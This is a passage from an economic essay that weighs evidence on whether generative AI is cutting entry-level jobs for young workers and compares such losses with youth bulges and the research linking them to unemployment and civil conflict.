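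(−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069) ≈ −0.178.

Young people's employment in exposed industries is about 16% lower than it would have been if it had followed the other three groups. The table gives each group's change as a percentage.

| Change in employment, 21 states | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
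| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Triple difference (logarithms) | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The relative decline is about as large as those after the two recessions, neither of which was related to generative AI. Each estimate has a margin of error of at least 0.07 either way, so the differences between them are not meaningful. Young people in these industries evidently suffer more than others when firms cut back for any reason. The size of the decline is therefore not enough to show that AI caused it, and Meng and Chen do not identify a cause.

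But the recent decline came without a recession. In ordinary periods between 2004 and 2019, the same calculation nearly always gave a result between −0.084 and +0.083. After the 2001 and 2008 recessions, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but since 2022 their employment has held up and may have grown. This could mean that AI is replacing beginners, or that firms have frozen hiring while keeping their existing staff. Meng and Chen also randomly reassigned the exposure labels among industries within the same broad sector, and about 12% of these arrangements produced a gap as large as the real one. Some of the decline may therefore come from changes across whole sectors, such as finance or information, rather than from differences in AI exposure among the industries within them.

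Meng and Chen then used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, with data up to September 2026. The triple difference by occupation was close to zero until the middle of 2025 and −0.127 afterwards. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was almost the same as in 2022, but it fell behind because other groups' employment grew. When they gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the estimate shrank to −0.020 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The survey results therefore point in the same direction as the payroll results, but give weak support for their size.

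The survey also measures the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who have a job, which is more relevant to the youth-bulge theory. It was 73.7% in 2019, 72.3% in the first ten months of 2022, and 72.0% between July 2025 and September 2026. The fall of 0.3 points since ChatGPT's release is tiny beside the changes in particular occupations. Young Americans have lost access to some good first jobs, but there is little sign yet that a growing share of them are without work.

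### Firms that use AI, and evidence from Europe

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the drop should be largest in firms that use it. Results differ among the studies that Meng and Chen review. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job postings and found that junior hiring slowed in firms that adopted generative AI. Baird and colleagues, however, found that firms that adopted Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, tended to hire more entry-level software engineers.

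In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no early-career decline specific to workplaces that had adopted AI. People often cite this as a null result, but according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), there was a decline in Denmark, and it was no worse in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. This is evidence against the simple explanation that firms buy AI and stop hiring juniors. It is weaker evidence that AI played no part, because firms may also hire less because of what they expect AI to do, or lose business to competitors that already use it.

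Palladino and colleagues found that French firms hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in highly exposed jobs, and also ended fewer of those contracts. That resembles the American pattern. Lodefalk and colleagues, using data on Swedish employers, pointed to laws that favour longer-serving staff, which give a firm that needs to shrink for any reason a motive to cut its newest workers first. They therefore do not take a gap between young and older workers as proof that technology is replacing people.

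Ozimek and Goldschlag raise a related doubt about the United States, where they found weaker employment among young adults both with and without degrees. Non-graduates do less of the office work at which AI excels, so a general problem for young workers would explain this pattern more easily than AI would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this doubt with their finding that, among occupations that employ few graduates, employment of young workers has fallen in those most exposed to AI, such as bank teller and file clerk, and grown in the least exposed.

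Job advertisements show that the remaining entry-level jobs are changing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed a sample of 9.4 million American postings from January 2021 to June 2025, using a language model to rate each job's exposure, meaning how much of it AI could do. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, about half of the decline in exposure came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, and about two-fifths from firms rewriting similar jobs to include fewer exposed tasks. Both changes affected junior postings. A young applicant may therefore find fewer openings and, in those that remain, demand for different skills, which employment counts do not capture.

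### AI, interest rates or a general hiring slowdown

The main rival explanation is higher interest rates. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When borrowing is more expensive, firms hire less, which hurts people looking for their first job. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) questions whether AI is responsible and points to wider economic forces.

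Several findings limit how much interest rates can explain. The occupations that usually suffer most when rates rise are in fields like construction, where AI can do little. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate for the occupations most exposed to AI moved only from −0.179 to −0.178. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) make the same case at more length in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software firms and banks. Tucker, using a different method, estimated that monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025. Meng and Chen's test was too weak to rule out such an effect.

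A general hiring slowdown is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Since 2022, both hiring and separations in the ADP sample have fallen for every age group and level of exposure. People with jobs are fairly safe in such a market, so it mainly hurts those looking for work. Many exposed occupations require a degree, so new workers typically start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze quickly reduces the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* identifies the low rate of hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties, and finds no large AI-induced losses in high-tech industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where this argument applies less.

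Remote work is a third possible cause. Natalia Emanuel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York quoted by CBS News, thinks it explains "the bulk of the rise in youth unemployment", because managers find it hard to train beginners from a distance. Among graduates under 29, unemployment averaged 3.1% in 2017–2019 and 3.7% in 2022–2025. Jobs that people can do from home are often ones that AI can do too, so the two causes are hard to separate. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues, applying the same method to payroll data, found that an effect of AI remained.

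The timing of the decline suggests more than one cause. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, which is very early for firms to have reorganised their work around it. Frank and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, place the start earlier still. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with their broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and their laboratory attributes the earlier losses mainly to causes other than AI on its dashboard. AI is probably responsible for part of the decline since 2024, especially in occupations where people delegate whole tasks to it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

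### Unemployment among young people

The official unemployment rate shows little of this. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports a rate of 4.0% for November 2026. The rate fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs.

Recent graduates are doing worse than workers as a whole. Unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed figures reported by the local news site FingerLakes1.com in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). This was the lowest rate in more than a year, but higher than the 3.6% recorded in March 2019. Among recent graduates who were employed, 42.5% had jobs that do not usually require a degree, the same share as at the end of 2025, when it was the highest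 since 2020.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a sudden rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and AI was in wide use. They found none compared with earlier summers, or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. Their result is compatible with the payroll findings, because a graduate who fails to become an analyst and works in a shop instead has missed out on an entry-level job in an exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

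### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. At a steady rate, that would mean losing about 13% of the remaining jobs each year. In the payroll sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen by about 3% a year since November 2022, and by between 3% and 5% in the latest year for the most exposed fifth. This group doesn't exactly match the one in Amodei's warning, since some entry-level workers are older than 25 and some young people in exposed occupations are not beginners, but the decline would have to be roughly four times as fast to match his forecast.

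Past employment is a poor guide to whether the decline will accelerate. A hiring freeze reduces the number of young workers gradually, as current employees grow older and nobody replaces them, so a sharp fall in recruitment this year would take several years to appear in full. The exposure scores are also based on what GPT-4 could do, and AI systems have become much more capable since. On the other hand, Amodei warned about what could happen, and growth in less exposed jobs has so far absorbed most of the young people whom the exposed occupations would once have hired. If those jobs stopped growing, as they already have for young women in the least exposed occupations, even the present rate of decline would begin to leave more young people out of work.

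## Fewer entry-level jobs compared with more young people

To compare forecasts about AI with research on youth bulges, one can calculate how much larger a cohort would have to be to hurt its members' job prospects as much as a halt in hiring beginners would. The calculation is simple when pay does not adjust, but it covers only a young person's chance of finding work at a given moment. It leaves out the money that a large generation spends. It also leaves out how long the effects last, since a large generation eventually grows old, while jobs that AI has taken over may stay closed to every generation that follows.

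### How a large cohort crowds itself

Easterlin based his theory on American experience. Families had few children during the Depression of the 1930s. Those children reached working age in a fast-growing post-war economy that was short of workers, so they earned well, married early and had many children of their own. Easterlin argued in *Birth and Fortune* that this next generation, the baby boomers, did worse simply because there were so many of them.

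In 1978, Easterlin predicted that young men's pay would recover by 1984, when smaller cohorts would be starting work, but it did not. Ruggles (2026) found in *The pig in the python* that Easterlin's theory fits American data from 1940 to 1980 but not afterwards. Apart from a rise in the 1990s, young men's real pay kept falling, and in 2015 it was 25% below its 1973 level.

Economists have found better support for a narrower claim, that members of a large cohort earn less relative to other workers than they otherwise would. In *Effects of Cohort Size on Earnings* (1979), Welch showed that young Americans' relative pay fell as their share of the workforce grew. At first, members of a large cohort earned less per hour and worked fewer hours and weeks. Later in their careers, only the gap in hourly pay remained, and it was smaller. David Card and Thomas Lemieux estimated in 2001 how readily employers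 substitute workers of one age for equally educated workers of another. Their results imply that a cohort 10% larger relative to the others earns roughly 2% less relative to them. The economist Simion reviewed this research and reports that studies consistently find a short-run loss of earnings but differ on how long it lasts.

The effect on unemployment is less clear. Sanders Korenman and David Neumark compared the unemployment rates of young and prime-age workers in 15 countries. *The Impact of Young Workers on the Aggregate Labor Market* (Shimer 1999) reports that they found an elasticity of about 0.5, so a youth share 10% larger raises the ratio of the young rate to the prime-age rate by about 5%. If youth unemployment were 12% and prime-age unemployment 6%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.1. A higher ratio could mean more unemployment among the young or less among prime-age workers.

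Bloom and Freeman (1986), in *The "Youth Problem"*, compared industrial countries during the baby boom and found that large cohorts mainly lowered young people's pay in some countries and their employment in others. One reason is the minimum wage. If it is above what employers would otherwise pay a beginner, pay cannot fall to that level and more young people go without work. To capture both effects, Bloom and Freeman multiplied a cohort's pay by its employment rate, both measured relative to older workers. If a cohort's relative pay is 10% lower than usual and its relative employment rate is 5% lower, its expected relative earnings are about 14% lower. The youth-bulge literature is mostly about joblessness, so a country where large cohorts mainly lower pay may not be a good test of its claims.

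### Shimer's contrary result

Robert Shimer, an economist then at Princeton, found that a larger youth share lowered unemployment. Shimer used data on the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1978 to 1996, and defined the youth share as people aged 16 to 24 divided by people aged 16 to 64. The equation was

log(unemployment rate) = (state effect) + (year effect) + γ × log(youth share)

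The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes national booms and recessions. The coefficient γ is the percentage change in the unemployment rate associated with a 1% rise in the youth share. Shimer estimated it at −1.3 for teenagers and −2.5 for workers aged 45 to 64. By these estimates, if a state's youth share rose from 20% to 22%, teenage unemployment would fall from 15% to about 13%, and unemployment among older workers from 5% to about 4%.

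To check whether young people had moved to states with plenty of jobs, Shimer predicted each state's youth share from its birth rates 16 to 24 years earlier, which later job openings could not have affected, and got similar results. The proposed explanation is that young workers take time to find a job that suits them, so a state with many of them has many people willing to change jobs. This would make it easier for firms to recruit, leading them to create more vacancies. Consistent with this, a 1% larger youth share went with about 0.8% more job creation in manufacturing and 0.7% more job destruction.

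The result contradicts the theory of cohort crowding less than it seems to. Older workers gained more than the young, so young people's relative position got worse, as the theory predicts. State data may also miss part of the harm. When the labour force grows, each worker has less machinery and equipment, which lowers pay and may raise unemployment. But investment flows easily between states, so a baby boom in one state spreads this harm over the whole country, and the year effect absorbs it.

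The estimates were also too large to believe. Shimer pointed out that, taken literally, they mean the baby boomers' arrival should have halved unemployment among prime-age workers. *Space and Time in Macroeconomic Panel Data* extended the data to 2005 and found that the link essentially disappeared. This happened because the original estimates were imprecise, not because the American economy had changed. Conditions in neighbouring states move together, so 51 states provide much less independent information than Shimer's method assumed, and the true margins of error were several times larger than the published ones. With the longer data and some allowance for the correlation between states, the estimate became positive and close to what conventional theory predicts, but its margin of error was still very large. State data therefore cannot show whether a large cohort raises young people's unemployment,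 though a large cohort does seem to lower their pay relative to older workers.

### When lost jobs and extra people have the same effect

A simple model shows why the loss of entry-level jobs might do the same thing. Suppose that firms employ two kinds of worker, young and older, and that their output is

Y = (θ_y·L_y^ρ + θ_o·L_o^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

L_y and L_o are the numbers of young and older workers. θ_y and θ_o measure how much each group contributes to production, so an AI system that does beginners' tasks lowers θ_y relative to θ_o. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one group with the other. If σ is 5, a 1% fall in young people's relative pay leads firms to employ about 5% more of them relative to older workers.

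Competing firms hire until the last worker in each group adds as much to output as that worker costs. One more young worker adds θ_y·(Y/L_y)^(1/σ), which is therefore the young wage, w_y. The older wage, w_o, is the same expression with o in place of y. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

ln(w_y/w_o) = ln(θ_y/θ_o) − (1/σ)·ln(L_y/L_o).

To compare the two shocks, we have to measure both in numbers of workers. Let D = σ·ln(θ_y/θ_o). A change in D is the change in the logarithm of the ratio of young to older workers that firms want when relative pay stays the same. The equation becomes

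ln(w_y/w_o) = (1/σ)·[D − ln(L_y/L_o)].

A fall of 0.1 in D and a rise of 0.1 in ln(L_y/L_o) each lower relative pay by 0.1/σ. Card and Lemieux estimated that σ is between 4 and 6, and at the midpoint of 5, relative pay falls by 2%.

This version assumes that pay falls until everyone who wants a job has one. In the payroll records, starting pay has barely responded to AI exposure, so the opposite assumption, that pay does not move at all, is probably closer to what has happened so far. Suppose there are J jobs for N young people, and a share s of the jobs disappears. Each young person now has J(1 − s)/N jobs. If instead the cohort had grown by a proportion g, each would have J/(N(1 + g)). The two are equal when

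g = 1/(1 − s) − 1.

Equivalent cohort growth is the percentage by which a cohort would have to grow, with the number of jobs unchanged, to produce the same ratio of young job-seekers to jobs as a given job loss. It rises faster than the job loss. Losing 20% of jobs is equivalent to 25% cohort growth, as in the example of the town's school-leavers, and losing 50% is equivalent to 100% growth.

### Three sizes of job loss

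In the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment fell by about 2% while total employment rose by about 6%. If young people's employment had kept pace with the total, they would have had 1.06 jobs for every one at the start, but they had 0.98, a shortfall of 7.5%. With the number of jobs unchanged, the number of young people would have to grow by about 8% (1.06/0.98 − 1) to produce the same shortfall in jobs per young person.

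The loss would be much larger if AI removed half of young people's jobs in exposed occupations, roughly what Amodei warned could happen to entry-level office work within five years. Those occupations employed 57% of the age group in the payroll records, so the group would lose 28.5% of its jobs. That would reduce jobs per young person as much as a cohort 40% larger would. In the most extreme case here, AI removes two thirds of young people's jobs across all occupations, which is equivalent to a cohort three times the size.

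For each result, the last column of the table shows what the youth share would be if the number of people aged 15 to 24 grew by the equivalent percentage and the number of older adults stayed the same. The starting share is 15%, which is typical of rich countries.

| | Share of young people's jobs lost | Equivalent cohort growth | Youth share, up from 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in US payrolls, 2022–26 | 7.5% | 8% | 16% |
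| Half the jobs in exposed occupations | 28.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Two thirds of all jobs | 67% | 200% | 35% |

Only the most extreme case would make a typical rich country comparable to one with the 35% youth share that Urdal associated with a much higher risk of conflict. Even then, the higher risk would follow only if joblessness is what made countries with large youth populations violent.

All three figures are upper bounds on AI's effect. The 8% is based on the assumption that AI caused the entire gap between young people and other workers, but high interest rates, remote work or a general hiring slowdown may have caused part of it. The 0.3-point fall in the household survey is equivalent to cohort growth of only 0.4%.

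The other two cases assume that nobody who loses a job in one occupation finds one in another. If half of those shut out of exposed occupations found other work, the equivalent cohort growth would fall from 40% to 17%. The estimate that 57% of young workers are in exposed occupations is probably too high for the country as a whole, because the payroll sample is biased towards exposed jobs. If the share were 40%, losing half of those jobs would match cohort growth of 25%.

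The baby boom helps show how large 40% is. According to Bloom and Freeman, the share of the US population aged 15 to 24 rose from 13.6% in 1960 to 18.8% in 1980, an increase of 38%. Most of these young people found work, at lower relative pay, but the increase was spread over twenty years. They also spread quite evenly across industries instead of crowding into those that had always employed many young people.

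Young people whom AI shut out of office work would have fewer other jobs to go to. Of every 100 jobs that the age group held at the start, 28.5 would disappear from the exposed occupations, and only 43 were in other occupations. Those other occupations would have to employ two thirds more young people to absorb everyone. In the payroll records, the number of young people in those occupations grew by about 10% in three and a half years.

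### Extra people also spend money

The conversion assumes that the number of jobs stays fixed when a cohort grows, which is unrealistic. More young people need more food, clothes and housing, and firms hire people to provide them. If Shimer's explanation is right, it is another reason for vacancies to grow with the number of young workers.

If jobs for young people grew half as fast as the cohort, a rate chosen only for illustration, the cohort would have to grow by 133%, not 40%, to leave its members as short of work as losing 28.5% of the jobs would. If jobs grew as fast as the cohort, no increase in its size would match the loss. So although the 40% is an upper bound on what AI does to jobs, it may understate how large a youth bulge would have to be to do the same harm.

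AI also adds to spending, because a firm that uses it instead of hiring beginners has lower costs. These lead to lower prices or higher profits, and customers and shareholders spend some of what they gain. Whether that creates jobs for beginners depends on what people buy. More spending on home care would create them, but more spending on software that needs few people would not.

A youth bulge adds both people and output, and output per person may fall if investment does not keep up. If AI replaces workers because it does the same tasks more cheaply, the country can produce more with the same population, even if AI creates no jobs. A government can tax part of the gain and share it.

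Supporting the young people shut out of work might not cost much at first. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the workers in the payroll sample, so losing 28.5% of their jobs would eliminate less than 3% of all jobs. Since young workers earn less than average, replacing all their lost pay would cost less than 3% of the total wage bill. A poor country with a youth bulge usually has neither the extra output nor the tax system to do this. Even in a rich country, the money might not reach the young, and transfers would not give them work experience.

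### Starting work in a bad year

The best evidence on how a shortage of first jobs affects people comes from recessions. Economists compare graduates who left university in a bad year with similar people who left a few years earlier or later. They generally find that the damage lasts well beyond the recession, but disagree about how long.

Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, a period that includes the deep recession of the early 1980s. Men who graduated in a worse national economy had a large pay loss that lasted for the whole period studied, up to two decades. They also worked in lower-level occupations, though they were no less likely to work. The Washington Examiner's *Recession does long-term damage to new careers* (2009) reports from an earlier version of the study that,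 for each additional percentage point of unemployment at graduation, pay was 6% to 8% lower at first and still about 2.5% lower after 15 years.

Later studies mostly found shorter-lived effects on pay. *Timing Law School* summarises 2016 results from Altonji, Kahn and Speer, who estimated that people graduating into a recession lose about 10% of their earnings in the first year, and that the loss shrinks to almost nothing within seven years. Kahn's first study covered one group in one decade, so the shorter estimate is probably a better guide for graduates in general.

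Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadians who graduated in a recession had lower earnings for ten years. They started at lower-paying employers and recovered by gradually moving to better ones. Graduates with the best prospects moved quickly, but the less advantaged could lose earnings permanently. Schwandt and von Wachter, in *Unlucky Cohorts*, studied Americans at all levels of education who started work between 1976 and 2015, and also found persistent losses, especially among the less advantaged. Increases in government support made up only part of these losses.

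Employment may take longer to recover than pay. Rothstein's *The Lost Generation* (2020) examined American graduates who entered the job market around the Great Recession of 2008–09. Their pay had caught up by their early thirties, but starting in a weak job market permanently reduced their chance of having a job. Employment among those who entered in 2010 and 2011 was two percentage points lower than earlier cohorts' experience would predict. This is closer to the kind of damage that matters for theories of conflict than Kahn's result, which was lower pay without lower employment, though it is not mass joblessness. Graduates who entered later had even lower employment, which Rothstein could not explain by the conditions they faced when they started.

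A bad start to a career lowers pay for about as long as belonging to a large cohort does. Bloom and Freeman found that the pay and unemployment of large cohorts in the United States converged within about a decade to the levels expected for a cohort of normal size. This supports comparing job losses with crowding over the first ten years of a career.

It is risky to assume that young people shut out by AI will also recover in ten years. After a recession, employers start hiring again, and people who took poor jobs can move to good ones. If AI is doing the junior work, that hiring may not resume. However, employers still want experienced workers in exposed occupations. In the payroll records, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Someone who gains relevant experience elsewhere might therefore get into these occupations later, but AI is removing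 the jobs where people used to gain it.

### One crowded generation or every new one

Bloom and Freeman distinguish generational crowding from problems of age. Crowding affects one generation throughout life, though a smaller generation after it may escape. A problem of age affects people only while they are young, but each new cohort faces it in turn. A lasting loss of entry-level jobs could combine the harms of both, because every new cohort would face it and the damage might last into middle age.

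Suppose that 100 people start looking for work each year and ten of them fail to find a proper first job. If each takes ten years to catch up, the number who are behind grows by ten a year and levels off at 100 after a decade. If they never catch up, it reaches 200 after twenty years, and the oldest are in their forties. If the shortage instead lasts only while one oversized generation is starting work, say five years, the number never exceeds 50. After twenty years, everyone in that group is around forty, older than most people who join a rebellion.

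Ruggles argues that Easterlin went wrong by looking only at people entering work and ignoring those already there. The American labour force grew by almost 25 million in the 1970s, with about half of the growth coming from the large baby-boom cohorts and half from women taking paid work. Most of these people stayed in their jobs for decades, so the smaller cohorts of the 1980s did not find the openings that Easterlin expected.

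Ruggles therefore adds up the growth of the labour force over the previous fifty years and divides it by the current working-age population. This index stayed high until about 2015, roughly when young people's pay stopped falling. The match is suggestive, but City Journal's *Generational Warfare at Work* (2026) rightly points out that broad trends moving together cannot prove that one caused the other. If Ruggles is right, a youth bulge also makes things harder for the next generation, so its effects are closer to those of a lasting loss of jobs.

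Young people can try to avoid a bad job market by studying for longer, and Kahn found that men who graduated in worse economies ended up with more education. This works best when the shortage of jobs is temporary, as in a recession. Students who wait while AI systems improve may graduate into a worse market. More study may also teach the wrong things, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge taught in textbooks and courses more easily than the knowledge people gain from practice. Places to study are scarce where a large youth cohort has outgrown the school system, but a rich country with shrinking cohorts should have room.

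Smaller future cohorts may help more. Annual births in the United States fell by 17% between 2007 and 2024, and the baby boomers are now retiring. Ruggles projects that in the 2030s more people will leave the American labour force than join it. Even with very high immigration, the net inflow would be the lowest since the 1930s. Ruggles accepts that AI might greatly reduce the demand for workers, but thinks the shortage of people will possibly, or even probably, matter more.

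The formula for equivalent cohort growth can account for a shrinking cohort. If AI removed 28.5% of young people's jobs while the cohort shrank by 17%, the ratio of young people to jobs would rise by 16% (0.83/0.715 − 1) instead of 40%. But people born in 2024 will not turn 22 until 2046, and Amodei's five-year period ends in 2030.

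## How much of the youth-bulge effect runs through unemployment

Urdal estimates that each extra percentage point of youth share raises the risk of a new conflict by more than 4%. This figure combines the effect of crowded job markets with every other effect of a young population. If AI removed entry-level jobs and the age structure stayed the same, only the job-market effect would apply.

### Two parts of one estimate

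Let S be the youth share, U the youth unemployment rate and R the logarithm of the yearly risk of a new conflict. Leaving out all other influences, a simple model is

R = c·U + d·S, with U = a·S.

Here a is the effect of a larger youth share on unemployment, c is the effect of unemployment on conflict, and d is the effect of youth share on conflict through every other path. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that an extra point of youth share changes R by a·c + d. Urdal's estimate of this sum is about 0.046, a 4.7% rise in risk. AI job losses would raise U without changing S, so their effect depends on c.

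Different values of a, c and d can produce the same sum of 0.046. Unemployment could be very dangerous (a high c) even though large cohorts mostly find work (a low a). Or unemployment could have no effect, in which case the whole 0.046 comes from d.

There is some evidence that d is not zero. Urdal describes his 2009 study with Bilal Barakat of 120 countries from 1970 to 2000. It found that large cohorts of young men raised the risk of conflict more where few men had secondary schooling. Jobs may explain part of this, since men with little schooling earn less, but a hiring freeze does not take away anyone's schooling. The term d also includes any effects of poverty and bad government that the control variables miss.

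### Whether large cohorts lack work

Countries with many young people mostly do not have high youth unemployment, though they should if youth bulges cause conflict through unemployment. IZA World of Labor's *Youth bulges and youth unemployment* compares countries by their youth ratio, the number of people aged 15 to 24 divided by the number aged 15 to 64. Among countries with a ratio of about 36%, youth unemployment ranged from under 5% in Madagascar and Niger to 55% in Namibia. Japan and Spain both had ratios of around 15%, but youth unemployment was 10% in Japan and 43% in Spain. *Political Violence and Youth Bulges* (Ibrahim 2019) covers 159 countries from 1971 to 2008. Youth unemployment averaged about 17% both in the tenth of its sample with the smallest youth shares and in the tenth with the largest.

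Comparing each country with itself over time is a better test. IZA World of Labor reports that, in such comparisons, a 10% higher youth ratio went with about 7% more youth unemployment, after allowing for economic growth. The figure was about 10% in rich countries. In low- and middle-income countries, where most civil conflicts happen, it was about 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

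The 3% figure makes it hard to believe that measured unemployment explains the whole youth-bulge effect. On Urdal's estimate, a country is 2.5 times as likely to have a new conflict if its youth share is 35% instead of 15%. If youth unemployment rises 3% for each 10% increase in the youth share, that difference would raise it only from, say, 15% to 19%. For those four points to explain all of the added risk, a country with twice the youth unemployment of another would have to be about twelve times as likely to have a new conflict.

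Unemployment is a poor measure of hardship in poor countries, however. Many people there cannot afford to be without work, so a large cohort may face lower pay and fewer hours instead. In Uganda, the official youth unemployment rate was only 5.4% in 2009. The data are also thin, with International Labour Organization figures for only 104 of a possible 1,705 African country-years between 1980 and 2010. The effect on young people's work in poor countries is therefore probably larger than 3% for each 10% increase in cohort size, but nobody knows by how much.

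### The Youth Risk Factor

Bricker and Foley (2013), in *The Effect of Youth Demographics on Violence*, tried to work around the lack of unemployment data with a Youth Risk Factor, the number of people aged 17 to 26 divided by the total labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). They start at 17 because few 15-year-olds now expect steady work. They think the important factor is how many young people a job market must absorb relative to its size.

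They first set up their data like earlier studies, with 134 countries and five-year steps. A larger ordinary youth share then went with more conflict, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. When they used annual data on 166 countries from 1996 to 2010, the estimate shrank by about three quarters and was no longer significant. Adding controls for trade, natural resources and secondary schooling brought it to practically zero. With the same controls, the Youth Risk Factor was significant, and a rise of 0.1 went with a conflict score about 0.15 higher.

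The average country had a Youth Risk Factor of 0.44 and a conflict score of 3.2, so the one-year effect of 0.15 points is about 5% of the average score. The equation also carries about 95% of a country's score into the next year, so, taken literally, it implies that a lasting rise of 0.1 in the Youth Risk Factor would add about 1.2 points after ten years.

Bricker and Foley conclude that pressure on the labour market causes youth violence, and that having many young people is not enough on its own. If they are right, a country that ran short of jobs for another reason would experience most of the youth-bulge effect. But their conflict score and their measure of labour-market pressure both have problems.

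The score comes from the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research, which rates each dispute from 1 (no violence) to 5 (war). Bricker and Foley add up the ratings of all a country's disputes. Uganda scored 13 in 2009, while a country whose only dispute was a full-scale war would have scored 5. Nine of Uganda's points came from disputes inside the country: four for fighting with the Lord's Resistance Army, three for deadly clashes over the Buganda kingdom's claim to autonomy, and two for a non-violent dispute with an Islamist group. The other four came from disputes with Sudan, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

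Bricker and Foley report that their results barely change if they count only internal disputes or only disputes between states. They offer this as reassurance, but it is awkward for their theory, because a shortage of jobs might drive young Ugandans into a rebel group but is not an obvious cause of a diplomatic argument about Lake Albert. If the Youth Risk Factor predicts both kinds of dispute equally well, it may be a proxy for something else about these countries. When Bricker and Foley tested only for the most serious cases, countries with a score above 4, which would include any full-scale war, the estimate was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

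The measure of pressure is a bigger problem for the comparison with AI. The Youth Risk Factor is the number of people aged 17 to 26 divided by the labour force, which includes the unemployed, so it stays the same when young people lose their jobs and keep looking for others. In a country with 25 people in that age group and a labour force of 100, the Youth Risk Factor is 0.25. If AI eliminates the jobs of five of the young people and all five keep looking for work, the figure is still 0.25. If all five give up, the labour force falls to 95 and the figure rises to 0.26. On Bricker and Foley's estimate, the country's conflict score would then rise by about 0.02.

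The Youth Risk Factor is high mostly where there are many young people or few older workers. Syria's was 0.88 in 2010, when young people were about a third of its adults, so only around two in five adults can have been in the labour force. The main reason is that few Syrian women had or sought paid work. The same is true of Iraq, Jordan, Algeria and Egypt, which also had very high values. These countries may well have had too few jobs for young people. But Syria's Youth Risk Factor would have been high even if every young Syrian who wanted a job had found one, so the measure's link with conflict is not evidence that unemployment was the cause.

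### When joblessness matters more than low pay

A large youth cohort can lower wages or leave people unemployed. Apolte (2014), in *Youth Bulges, Insurrections, and Politico-Economic Institutions*, built an economic model in which the difference matters. A small elite runs the government, owns all the productive assets and taxes wages. A rival elite has seized part of the economy and pays people to join an insurrection. Everyone else divides their time between ordinary work and insurrection, depending on which is worth more to them.

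In a simplified version, suppose a day's work is worth 10 after tax and a day with the rebels is worth 3. If people can work as much as they like, nobody joins the rebels, even if wages fall by 20%, since 8 is still more than 3. But if employers will buy only 70% of the time people want to sell, the remaining 30% earns nothing, and the rebels' offer of 3 becomes attractive. A shortage of jobs can therefore bring recruits to a rebellion that a sizeable pay cut would not.

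Large cohorts in rich countries have often lowered young people's pay relative to that of older workers, while AI seems so far to have reduced hiring and left starting pay almost unchanged. If Apolte's model is right, the loss of entry-level jobs could raise the risk of civil conflict more than cohort crowding that reduces young people's earnings by the same amount.

The model also allows for high unemployment without rebellion. This happens if people expect to gain nothing from joining the rebels, because they are loyal to the government or do not believe that the rebels will pay. Apolte adds that if newcomers can enter business and politics freely, a rival elite has nothing to gain by organising an insurrection. Most rich democracies are much closer to this case than to the kleptocracy in the model. A youth bulge also has effects in the model that AI would not reproduce, since Apolte assumes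 that young people are less productive at work and more willing to take risks. The paper does not test these assumptions. The model concerns organised attempts to seize power, and Apolte accepts that a large cohort whose careers are blocked might riot without any organiser.

### Testing unemployment and cohort size together

In *Rebellious Youth*, Gerling (2018) tested the idea with post-Cold War data from 119 countries. Gerling measured each youth cohort by its size at birth so that wars would not distort the age data. Rising unemployment was more likely to lead to conflict where the youth cohort was large. The effect of a large cohort also depended on the quality of labour and business regulation, on political institutions and on ethnic tensions.

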